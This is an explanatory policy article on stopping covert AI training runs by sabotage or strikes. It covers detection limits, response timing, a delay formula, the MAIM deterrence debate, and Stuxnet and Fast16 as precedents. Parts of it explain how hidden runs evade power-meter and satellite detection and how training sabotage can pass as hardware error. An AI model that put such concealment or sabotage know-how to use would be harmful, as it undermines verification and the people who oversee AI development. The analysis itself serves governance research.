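# Sabotage and military strikes to halt a detected covert AI training run

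## What it takes to stop a training run in time

A state might use sabotage or military strikes to stop a rival that is secretly training a dangerous AI model. Covert sabotage is interference that degrades a project without revealing who interfered, or that anyone did. A kinetic strike is a physical attack with weapons such as missiles, bombs or drones. States have used both against nuclear programs, and AI policy proposals have since taken up the idea. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's projects.

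Whether sabotage or a military strike could work depends heavily on timing. Training takes weeks or months and produces a file containing the trained model. Once that file exists, its owner can copy it, and attacking the machines that produced it will no longer keep the model out of the owner's hands.

### The run and its parts

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data. The computers pass a batch of data through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model, on the same computers or on others.

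Training an advanced AI model on a single computer would take far too long, so developers use a cluster, a large group of AI chips linked to train one model together. According to leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. The article also includes an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would take at least 200,000 chips. Runs have also grown longer, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, expects those behind the most advanced models to reach a limit of about nine months by around 2027.

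Chips and cables fail often in a cluster of that size, so developers save checkpoints during the run. A checkpoint is a copy of the run's full state, including the current weights and whatever else the software needs to resume from the same point. If a fire destroys the cluster and a checkpoint survives elsewhere, the project loses its machines and the work done since that checkpoint, but it keeps the weeks of work before it.

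### Covert runs and how they come to light

A covert run is one that the developer hides from rivals or inspectors, often in breach of an agreement. Proposed agreements differ in what they would forbid. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a pact under which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation. The pact would permit such a run if its owner declared it and accepted monitoring, so the offence is the secrecy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting frontier development itself, and identifies covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one way the agreement might fail.

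A state can hide a training run in a secret data center, or it can use a known data center for a job it has not declared. Detection can be fast at a known site where someone measures the electricity. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a statistical test that catches most disguised runs within a day. The strongest disguise still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more compute (computing power, here counted in arithmetic operations) to bring the model to the same quality. On the same chips, that would stretch a 100-day run to 193 days, giving the other side three more months to notice and react.

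A site has to be found before anyone can meter its electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data center can be before the usual detection methods fail. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws some 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size, so satellites can mostly pick it out. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a shipping container.

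Those estimates assume that the owner makes no effort to hide. If the owner does try to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think concealment at the upper end would be difficult. According to Transformer, an H100 is equivalent to about three of the older chips that OpenAI used for GPT-4. That makes GPT-4's cluster equivalent to some 8,000 H100s, at or just below the bottom of Koopmanschap and Barten's range. A state could plausibly hide a run of that size, but a run on 200,000 chips would be much harder to hide.

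Detection here means the moment when another state first obtains evidence that points to the run. This may happen on the first day, halfway through, or never. The evidence may be only a photograph of a cooling plant or one informant's report.

### From first detection to effect

Several things have to happen between that evidence and a halted run, and each takes time.

A large data center training a forbidden model can look the same from outside as one answering ordinary customers' questions, so analysts first have to confirm which they have found. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states work together to reduce the risk of attacks on data centers that only run consumer services. Under Daley's pact, a joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access where they did not match, but the request would alert the suspect.

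Leaders must then decide whether to act, and better instruments will not settle that question. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to tell earthquakes from underground nuclear tests and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. A government about to attack another country's data center would face a much harder judgment of this kind. It would probably try milder measures first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, pressure starts with standard tools such as diplomacy and economic sanctions, and the training run continues in the meantime.

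Preparation comes next, unless it began earlier. Barnett and Scher point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that governments are slow and may not develop the sabotage methods they need quickly enough. Finally, the attack has to take effect. A bomb works at once, but interference that must stay unnoticed may have to do its damage gradually.

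The response time is the time from first detection to the moment the attack takes effect. The attack is in time only if the response time is shorter than the time left in the run at detection. If a state notices a 100-day run on day 30, it has 70 days to respond. If it notices a nine-month run after one month, it has eight months, so the trend toward longer runs has on the whole helped the attacker.

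Barnett and Scher say that rivals must be able to detect and respond to cheating faster than the breakout time, the time a country needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level of AI. Breakout time starts when the cheating starts, so it includes the days before anyone notices. Barnett and Scher add that large training runs may be fairly easy to sabotage. But if a dangerous model needs only a small amount of further training on top of an existing one, other states could find it very difficult to get any early warning or to prevent that training.

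The time available can also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading state that has paused its AI development and a follower that may cheat. The leader responds to cheating by restarting its own research, which is far milder than an attack but faces a similar time limit. Detection and response together must take less time than the follower needs to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. In the model, a follower that cheats at the outset needs 12 months to catch up. If it complies for a year first, it needs only 8.61 months, and if it complies for two years, 5.74. If detection and response together took eight months, the leader would act in time during the first year but too late by the end of the second. A plan of attack could also become too slow if more and better chips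 let a cheat finish the forbidden run sooner.

A state can shorten the time between detecting a training run and stopping it by preparing to act while it is still confirming what it detected. The parties to an agreement can also settle beforehand, as they would under Daley's, what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are. Confirmation is the dangerous step to hurry, because rushing it raises the chance of attacking the wrong building.

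### Preventing, delaying and deterring

"Stopping" a run can mean preventing the model from ever being trained, delaying it, or deterring the rival from trying. Much of the disagreement about sabotage and strikes comes from switching between these meanings.

Permanently preventing the model is the hardest aim. A state that has lost a cluster still has its engineers, its data and its reasons for wanting the model, and it can buy, build or borrow other chips. To keep it from ever finishing, the attacker would have to stop each new attempt, cut off the state's access to chips entirely, or change its mind. Barnett and Scher doubt that sabotage can be repeated indefinitely, since each attack uses up a method and shows the victim where to strengthen its defenses.

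Delay is the more realistic aim for a single attack. It is useful only if the attacker uses the time to catch up, prepare defenses, or negotiate.

Deterrence ideally makes the attack unnecessary. Barnett and Scher note that the mere threat of sabotage could be enough to keep AI progress slow if several conditions hold. Both sides must understand where the red line is, and outsiders must be able to monitor it. The state making the threat must have the means and the will to carry it out. The harm must be large enough to matter, and the rival must weigh costs and benefits roughly as expected. A rival that expects the attack to come after the run has finished has little reason to hold back. A government that expects to lose only a few weeks may well take the risk too, although it would also have to consider the price of the cluster and whatever else the attacker might do.

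### How long the delay lasts

An attack can be in time and still achieve very little. A simple formula gives the delay, meaning how much later the project finishes the model because of the attack:

**delay = a + (R + L)/s − R**

Here *a* is the number of days the project needs to get replacement compute. *R* is the number of days the run had left, at full speed, when the attack hit. *L* is the number of days of work lost since the last surviving checkpoint. *s* is the speed of the replacement compute relative to the original, so *s* = 0.5 means half as fast.

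The delay is the difference between the project's finishing dates with and without the attack. Without the attack, the project would have finished *R* days after the date of the attack. With it, the project waits *a* days for other machines, then does the remaining work and redoes the lost work. This work would take *R* + *L* days at the old speed, so it takes (*R* + *L*)/*s* days at the new one.

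In a hypothetical case, a training run is planned to last 100 days. A rival detects it on day 30 and strikes on day 80, a response time of 50 days, with 20 days of the run left. The strike destroys the cluster, and 30 days later the project finds half as much compute elsewhere.

Suppose a checkpoint one day old survives. The project then has 21 days of work left, which take 42 days at half speed. The delay is 30 + 42 − 20 = 52 days, and the model is ready on day 152. If no checkpoint survives, the project must start again. The full 100 days of work take 200 days at half speed, and the delay is 30 + 200 − 20 = 210 days. The same strike therefore delays the project about four times as long if it also destroys every saved copy.

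The best time to strike also depends on whether a checkpoint survives. Had the attack come on day 40, with 60 days to go, the delay would have been 92 days with a day-old checkpoint and 170 days with none. An early strike causes more delay if a checkpoint survives, because more of the run is left for the slower machines, while a late strike causes more if none survives, because it destroys more finished work. Most attackers would be unsure about the checkpoints and so could not tell which timing is better, and waiting also risks letting the run finish before the strike.

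With a fresh checkpoint, nearly all of the delay depends on *a* and *s*, which are how soon the project finds other chips and how many it finds. If it had an equally fast cluster ready, the delay would shrink from 52 days to one. An AI company might have enough other chips to do this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, generating data and models they never release. Such a company could pause its experiments and use those chips to finish the run. But a covert project that has struggled to hide one cluster may not have a second, unless its government hands over chips from the open economy.

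The formula assumes that the replacement arrives all at once, that the attack spares the staff, and that nobody strikes the second cluster. A second strike would add a second delay, but the attacker would first have to find the new site and go through the whole chain again.

How much a 52-day delay matters depends on how close the race is. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written by the head of Anthropic, calls a six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six months to a year. By that measure, even a 52-day delay could decide who finishes first, and a 210-day delay could erase a country's entire lead. For a government that wants time to negotiate a ban or learn how to make such models safe, 52 days would provide very little of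 the time it needs.

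## The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal of 2025

Two years before MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions, even for governments and militaries. He wanted governments to track every AI chip sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, because he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody built it without far better safety knowledge.

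In *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay from MIRI, David Abecassis writes that the airstrike plan assumes outsiders can monitor AI progress and interrupt it early enough to keep anyone from building a smarter-than-human system. MAIM rests on the same assumptions but does not need a treaty. Each power threatens the other's projects out of fear for itself.

### Why a state would threaten a rival's project

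*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in March 2025. Its authors were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the argument and answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

The proposal argues that states have reason to fear a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent and field new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a way to neutralize their nuclear forces. Other states could not rely on its good intentions. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence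 peacefully. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, including its allies.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to such dominance is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. A lead of a few months matters little while every country advances at a similar pace, but it could become an enormous gap in ability if the leader's research suddenly speeds up.

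The next step in the argument is that frightened states would act against a rival's project, and could do so fairly easily. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, are too large and too hot to bury easily. They also describe security at most AI companies as lax, and the supply chains for the best chips as so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could defend against all this, but only with time and money that it would rather spend on AI. A government that expects its rivals to wreck a project before it is finished has little reason to start it.

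Critics have questioned the argument's first step. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists demanding conditions for a decisive advantage, including that a state seeking to dominate a nuclear-armed rival must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can accept. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that no country may ever get far enough ahead. In April 2025, they thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model if it wanted to.

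A comment below their essay defends MAIM but accepts much of this. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to attack. But fear of a large gap can provoke an attack even if the gap would never have opened. *Demonstrating Restraint* also says that foreign governments might be extremely worried despite the technical obstacles.

### The escalation ladder

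An escalation ladder is a list of actions that rivals could take against each other, ordered by severity. In MAIM it begins with espionage, which does no damage itself but guides every later decision. The next step is covert sabotage, such as the Stuxnet worm's damage to Iranian centrifuges. The third is an overt cyberattack, which disrupts the project and also serves as a warning because the victim cannot miss it. The fourth is a kinetic strike on the data center or the infrastructure it needs. The last is broader hostilities, which threaten assets unrelated to AI.

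Abecassis gives two reasons for escalating step by step: the rival gets a chance to back down, and an attacker who doubts whether a mild measure will work can try it before a harsher one. But each failed attempt uses up time. If the first sabotage comes on day 80 of a 100-day run, the attacker has only 20 days to find out whether it worked, choose a harsher measure and carry it out. This is a particular problem for covert sabotage, because its effects may appear slowly and be hard to measure from outside.

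Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep escalation from leading to war. Rivals should tell each other which projects they find intolerable and how they would respond. Developers should build large data centers in remote places, so that a strike would kill few people. States should arrange AI-assisted inspections and ways to verify where data centers or chips are. They should also avoid defending their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

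The advice against hardening follows from the escalation ladder, because if a project can resist mild attacks, a rival that still wants to stop it has only severe ones left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

Barnett and Scher point out that projects left open to sabotage would need security strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the work. A rival government with that much access could probably steal the model too.

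*Superintelligence Strategy* presents the threat of attack as leverage for demanding inspections. Abecassis calls this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot see, and it needs inspections to see it. The state could threaten something else the rival values until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with their own espionage and sabotage and agree on verification later. They doubt that governments would accept inspections without that pressure. Their answer works only if espionage is good enough to make the first threats credible.

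### Acting first instead of retaliating

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. MAD deters an attack through the near-certainty of retaliation afterward, whereas under MAIM a state acts before the event it fears.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a small model to explain why retaliation would come too late in an AI race. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worth launching only if the value of winning exceeds

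**V\* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π**

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can answer, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I is the cost of mounting the strike. Set I to 1 and D to 100. If the strike has an even chance of success, winning must be worth at least 102. If it has one chance in ten, winning must be worth at least 910. As π approaches zero, no prize is large enough, and both sides wait.

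In the model's AI race, the loser has no such second strike. If the winner controls its AI, it dominates the loser in every field, and if it loses control, both are ruined. A state that shares this view has to act before its rival finishes. However, the assumption of total dominance is much stronger than *Demonstrating Restraint* would accept. A country that kept a working nuclear arsenal could still threaten the winner.

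Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD point by point and find that it lacks most of the features that make MAD stable. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see it in time and knows where to retaliate. AI develops gradually and perhaps in secret, the victim of sabotage may never learn who did it, and the sabotage may fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the comparison was only a teaching aid, and that critics are judging a system of preemption by the standards of retaliation. They argue that anonymous sabotage can still deter, because a developer has reason to fear losing a project no matter who sabotages it. They prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. An earlier presentation of the proposal distinguished less carefully between preemption and retaliation. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls on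 the United States to make clear that destabilizing projects "will provoke retaliation".

I think the reply succeeds on attribution but leaves MAIM with a harder task.

Nuclear retaliation can deter a first attack even though it undoes none of the damage. Preemption, however, has to stop the project. If the attack comes too late or does too little, the attacker still faces the AI it feared and has also angered the AI's owner.

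The other drawback is pressure to move quickly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his account, the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being able to gain by doing so. The victim of a strike may also still retaliate.

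### Red lines and what outsiders can see

A red line is an announced or understood limit that brings a response if crossed. Wildeford and Delaney ask where China would draw one if the United States approached superintelligence gradually. The leading country could use "salami slicing", advancing in steps too small for any one to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. They say disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is engineering the next generation without human help. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A developer might already have AI systems writing ordinary software on their own, and could switch them to designing successors or cyberweapons with little outward change.

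Drawing the line earlier creates other problems. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended that. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities considerably after the main training run. A line that covered all these cases would forbid much of the ordinary progress that *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to preserve.

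Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly notes that NATO countries have never specified exactly what would make them shoot at Russian aircraft nearby. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if all other communication fails, a state can use mild sabotage to tell a rival it has gone too far.

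These examples show that a vague threat can work, but they involve acts that the targeted country can easily see, such as a blackout or an intruding aircraft. A recursion happens inside the developer's computers, so a rival would have to guess both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it.

Jason Ross Arnold examines the difficulty of monitoring rivals' AI progress in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms may matter just as much and are much harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with its R1 model, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Monitoring must also cover many laboratories, and governments may spread false information to make their progress look slower. Spying is also provocative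 because the access used to track a rival's progress can be used to steal its secrets.

Arnold writes that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and launch an unnecessary attack. Or it might miss a new model design and not react. Each side would also know that the other was making such guesses, so a state that expected an attack might strike first.

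Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict likelier, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened states would resort to sabotage anyway, and would make fewer mistakes if they had inspections and an escalation ladder that all sides understood. Whether they are right depends on what states would do without the doctrine. Mazarr, writing some months later, saw no sign that Washington or Beijing was yet thinking in terms of a sudden, decisive defeat. If governments were never going to attack, a doctrine of preparing to attack could create the danger it is meant to manage.

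### Whether there would be time to respond

Even a visible red line is useless if the project finishes before anyone can react. Hendrycks, when he first proposed the recursion as a red line, wrote that it would likely take months and that others could notice and disrupt it. Abecassis replied that some people find it plausible that a recursion would happen too quickly for this. Hendrycks and Khoja restated the objection as "days to weeks", a range Abecassis had not given, and answered that most projections run from months to years. Arnold considers a more extreme possibility, the "fast takeoff" of minutes, hours or days that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014.

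Delaney largely agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja that an intelligence explosion would be rapid by historical standards, but that its early stages would probably last long enough for a watchful rival to notice. The main exception would be an unexpected breakthrough, which Delaney thinks is unlikely given how steadily AI has advanced. Delaney also thinks MAIM works best when progress is slow enough to give the rival warning but too fast for the rival to keep up without attacking.

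The length of the recursion is only part of the problem, because the leader keeps pulling ahead while its rival prepares. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagining AI that does a decade of research in a year, or in a month. Suppose the rival continues at today's pace and needs 30 days to respond. At a decade per year, the leader makes 300 days of progress at today's pace in that time, so its lead grows by about nine months. At a decade per month, its lead grows by almost ten years, or by more than two years if the rival responds in a week. Altman's speeds are illustrations, and a real recursion would probably start more slowly. But they show why a rival could have months before superintelligence arrives and still lose most of its chance in the first few weeks.

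The leader may also become harder to attack as it advances. Mazarr notes that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could prevent the attack altogether. The rival would then have to attack before the leader's AI can defend the data centers, and the AI may be able to do that well before the leader has any new weapons.

By October 2026, the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress had arguably begun, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which points to the crucial role of AI coding agents. This is still AI-assisted research in Hendrycks and Khoja's terms, so it cannot show how long a fully autonomous recursion would take, but it is evidence against the idea that one would begin without warning. It also makes the red line harder to apply, because human involvement may shrink gradually, leaving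 no obvious date when the recursion starts.

For the longer run, Rendall and colleagues cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in a decade if it keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. That would average ten times the ordinary pace, the same as the slower of Altman's two speeds. Skeptics reply that new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. Mazarr likewise expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, and to take years to deliver many of its practical advantages. If they are right, a rival would have plenty of time to respond but much less reason to use force.

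If the recursion proves too close to superintelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja would fall back on earlier red lines with wider safety margins, supported by inspections. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Chip factories and data centers take a long time to build, and outsiders can monitor them more easily than research. But such limits would also delay useful AI. They would bring MAIM close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2023.

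### Whether the threat would deter

Even if a state can see a rival's project and has time to attack it, the threat may not change the rival's mind. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in a 2025 response to MAIM that a state that halts its own AI program loses essentially as much as one that suffers an attack, because both lose the program.

Let *p* be the chance that an attack on a state's AI program succeeds, *V* the value of reaching superintelligence first, and *C* whatever the state loses in a successful attack beyond the program itself. If giving up is worth nothing, the expected value of racing is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*. When *C* is zero, racing is better than giving up at any *p* below 1. If the attack has a 90% chance of success, racing is a bad bet only when *C* exceeds one ninth of *V*, which is a very large loss if *V* is world domination.

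Deterrence by denial means threatening to make an action fail, while deterrence by punishment means threatening further harm in response. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can stop a rival from building superintelligence, because developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved copy. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development. These games are a small sample and reflect their players' beliefs about sabotage. If denial only delays a rival, deterrence also requires a threat of punishment, which involves the most dangerous steps on the escalation ladder.

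Mazarr also doubts that such attacks are feasible, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a campaign against a whole AI industry, but a much weaker one to an attack on a single covert run in one or two buildings, if the attacker knows which buildings they are.

The algebra leaves out the important fact that MAIM is supposed to be mutual. A state that gives up its own project may no longer have to fear its rival's, so giving up can be worth more than nothing. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

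Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. Threats aimed at the recursion could steer developers toward safer methods. A rival that insisted on racing would have to spend resources on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They hope MAIM will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can arrange something more stable, rather than prevent it permanently.

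Delaney estimates the odds that MAIM would achieve even a modest success, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Each step is more likely than not, but multiplied together they give MAIM only about a 25% chance of slowing AI by six months or more. These figures are one analyst's judgment.

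Barnett and Scher examine a broader version, which they call the Threat of Sabotage regime, as one of four possible futures for AI. They rate its risk of war as high, its risks of losing control of AI and of locking in a bad political order as medium, and its risk of misuse as low. They prefer an internationally agreed halt, which they rate as equally or less risky in every category. To make the sabotage regime more stable, they suggest surveillance like that under the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed countries to fly over one another's territory. States could also dismantle some data centers, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, so that a state that cheated would need longer to get ahead.

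Enough of these changes would make the regime resemble the agreed halt. Without them, no amount of deterrence between rivals would address the risk that the United States and China both rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it, which could happen even if each trusted the other not to seek dominance.

The idea still has supporters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also outlined how threats to data centers might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Some of the RAND critics instead want AI programs to be better protected. Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure in case the promise fails. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*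 (2026), Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry, so that the United States could ride out the transition without a war. As these protections get stronger, a MAIM threat can achieve less without a major attack.

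## Stuxnet and covert sabotage of a running project

*Superintelligence Strategy* likens the covert sabotage of a training run to Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Insiders or hackers would interfere with the training so that the finished model performed poorly. Stuxnet is an obvious precedent because it worked inside a closely guarded state project for almost three years before anyone found it. But analysts still disagree about how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program, and a training run is easier to repair than an enrichment plant.

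### What happened at Natanz

The Natanz plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope needed for nuclear fission. The attackers prepared for about two years. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, they registered servers for the operation in November 2005 and ran a successful test in the United States in early 2006, after which President George W. Bush gave his approval. A Dutch agent secretly installed Stuxnet in the fall of 2007. This required physical access because the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet.

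*Fully Operational* (2025), the journalist Kim Zetter's testimony to the US Congress, describes how Stuxnet hid its sabotage. It recorded the plant's normal readings for about a month, then disturbed some of the centrifuges for minutes to a couple of hours while showing the engineers the old readings. It then left the machines alone for weeks before repeating the attack. The engineers knew that something was wrong with the centrifuges but could not find the cause. Zetter infers that the attackers wanted small, repeated damage that would buy time for diplomacy, since a sudden mass failure would have looked suspicious. In 2010, a newer version spread far beyond Natanz and exposed the attack.

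Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant in late 2009 or early 2010, Albright, Brannan and Walrond found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), an assessment from the Institute for Science and International Security. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed there at the peak in November 2009. UN inspectors' cameras recorded workers hauling away crate after crate of broken equipment, Warrick reported in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (2011).

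These centrifuges also broke often without sabotage. Officials close to the inspectors told Albright and colleagues that failures could reach 10% a year, or about 870 machines for a plant of that size. Iran therefore lost somewhat more centrifuges in a few months than it would have lost to ordinary failures in a bad year.

The plant significantly increased its production of low-enriched uranium between November 2009 and February 2010, around the time of the heavy breakage, and kept up the higher rate for months. It did so even though the number of cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) enriching uranium in the worst-hit section had fallen from 12 in June 2009 to six that November. Albright and colleagues think the operators may have hurried to replace broken machines in the cascades that were producing. Production was still far below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve, and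 between February and August 2010 the plant used more uranium gas for each unit of product.

### Why estimates of the delay differ

In 2012, David Sanger reported in the New York Times that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. Albright's institute was more cautious. In a later report, quoted in the newspaper Iran Times, it called the effect significant and said that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

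Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the evidence of damage is circumstantial and that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed. It may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in the plant's security. *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (Physics Today, 2013) reports Barzashka's finding that Iran had more centrifuges and was enriching uranium to higher levels after Stuxnet was discovered than before.

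People disagree about how much Stuxnet set Iran back partly because they measure it differently. The setback looks serious if measured by broken or idle centrifuges, but very small if measured by kilograms of enriched uranium. Even if production rose, it could have been lower than it would have been without Stuxnet, and nobody knows how much uranium Iran would have enriched in that case.

The cause of the breakage is also uncertain. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* points out that there is no public information on how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause. Albright and colleagues thought it possible that Iran had built one batch of centrifuges badly, but this would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing.

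All these analysts had unusually good evidence, because international inspectors visited Natanz, filmed it and published figures every quarter. A government that sabotaged a covert training run would have no comparable evidence, and might not know for months whether the sabotage had had any effect.

### Sabotage that passes for bad luck

Fast16, a less famous program, more closely resembles the sabotage of a training run because its target was a computation. Researchers at the security firm Symantec confirmed in 2026 that it was designed to falsify simulations of nuclear explosions. Engineers would see slightly lower pressures than the simulation had produced and conclude that their bomb design had failed. Zero Day reports that the code dates from 2005, that its target was probably Iran, and that the United States, Israel or an ally probably made it. Albright, quoted in the article, expects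 that it wasted the engineers' time and hurt their morale, but this is an informed guess, since it is not clear that the victims ever found the program.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such interference is easy to hide in a training run, because the outcome is hard to predict even without bugs. If a new model turns out worse than its developers hoped, they may blame the data or their own design. They could then spend months fixing the wrong thing, as Fast16's makers seem to have intended for Iran's engineers.

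Sabotage can also be mistaken for the effects of faulty chips. Silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result without any warning, happens regularly in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

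To see what these errors do, Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because they computed wrongly. During the main training, the loss (the measure of error that developers watch) stayed similar on both, although the models' weights gradually diverged. The researchers also fine-tuned models, or trained them further for a particular task. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines performed about as well as the one fine-tuned on a healthy machine, but on some machines the loss suddenly jumped, and in some cases this ruined the weights completely.

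These results are only partly encouraging for a saboteur. Developers who look only at the loss can miss faulty arithmetic, but many of the errors they miss do little harm. So interference mild enough to pass for ordinary noise may leave the project with a good model.

An error can still be hard to see and harmful. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into the training of small models. Some caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training went on, while others barely changed the loss but did lasting damage. The team also built a defense that kept training close to normal and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. A project that feared sabotage would probably accept that slowdown.

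### How well developers notice

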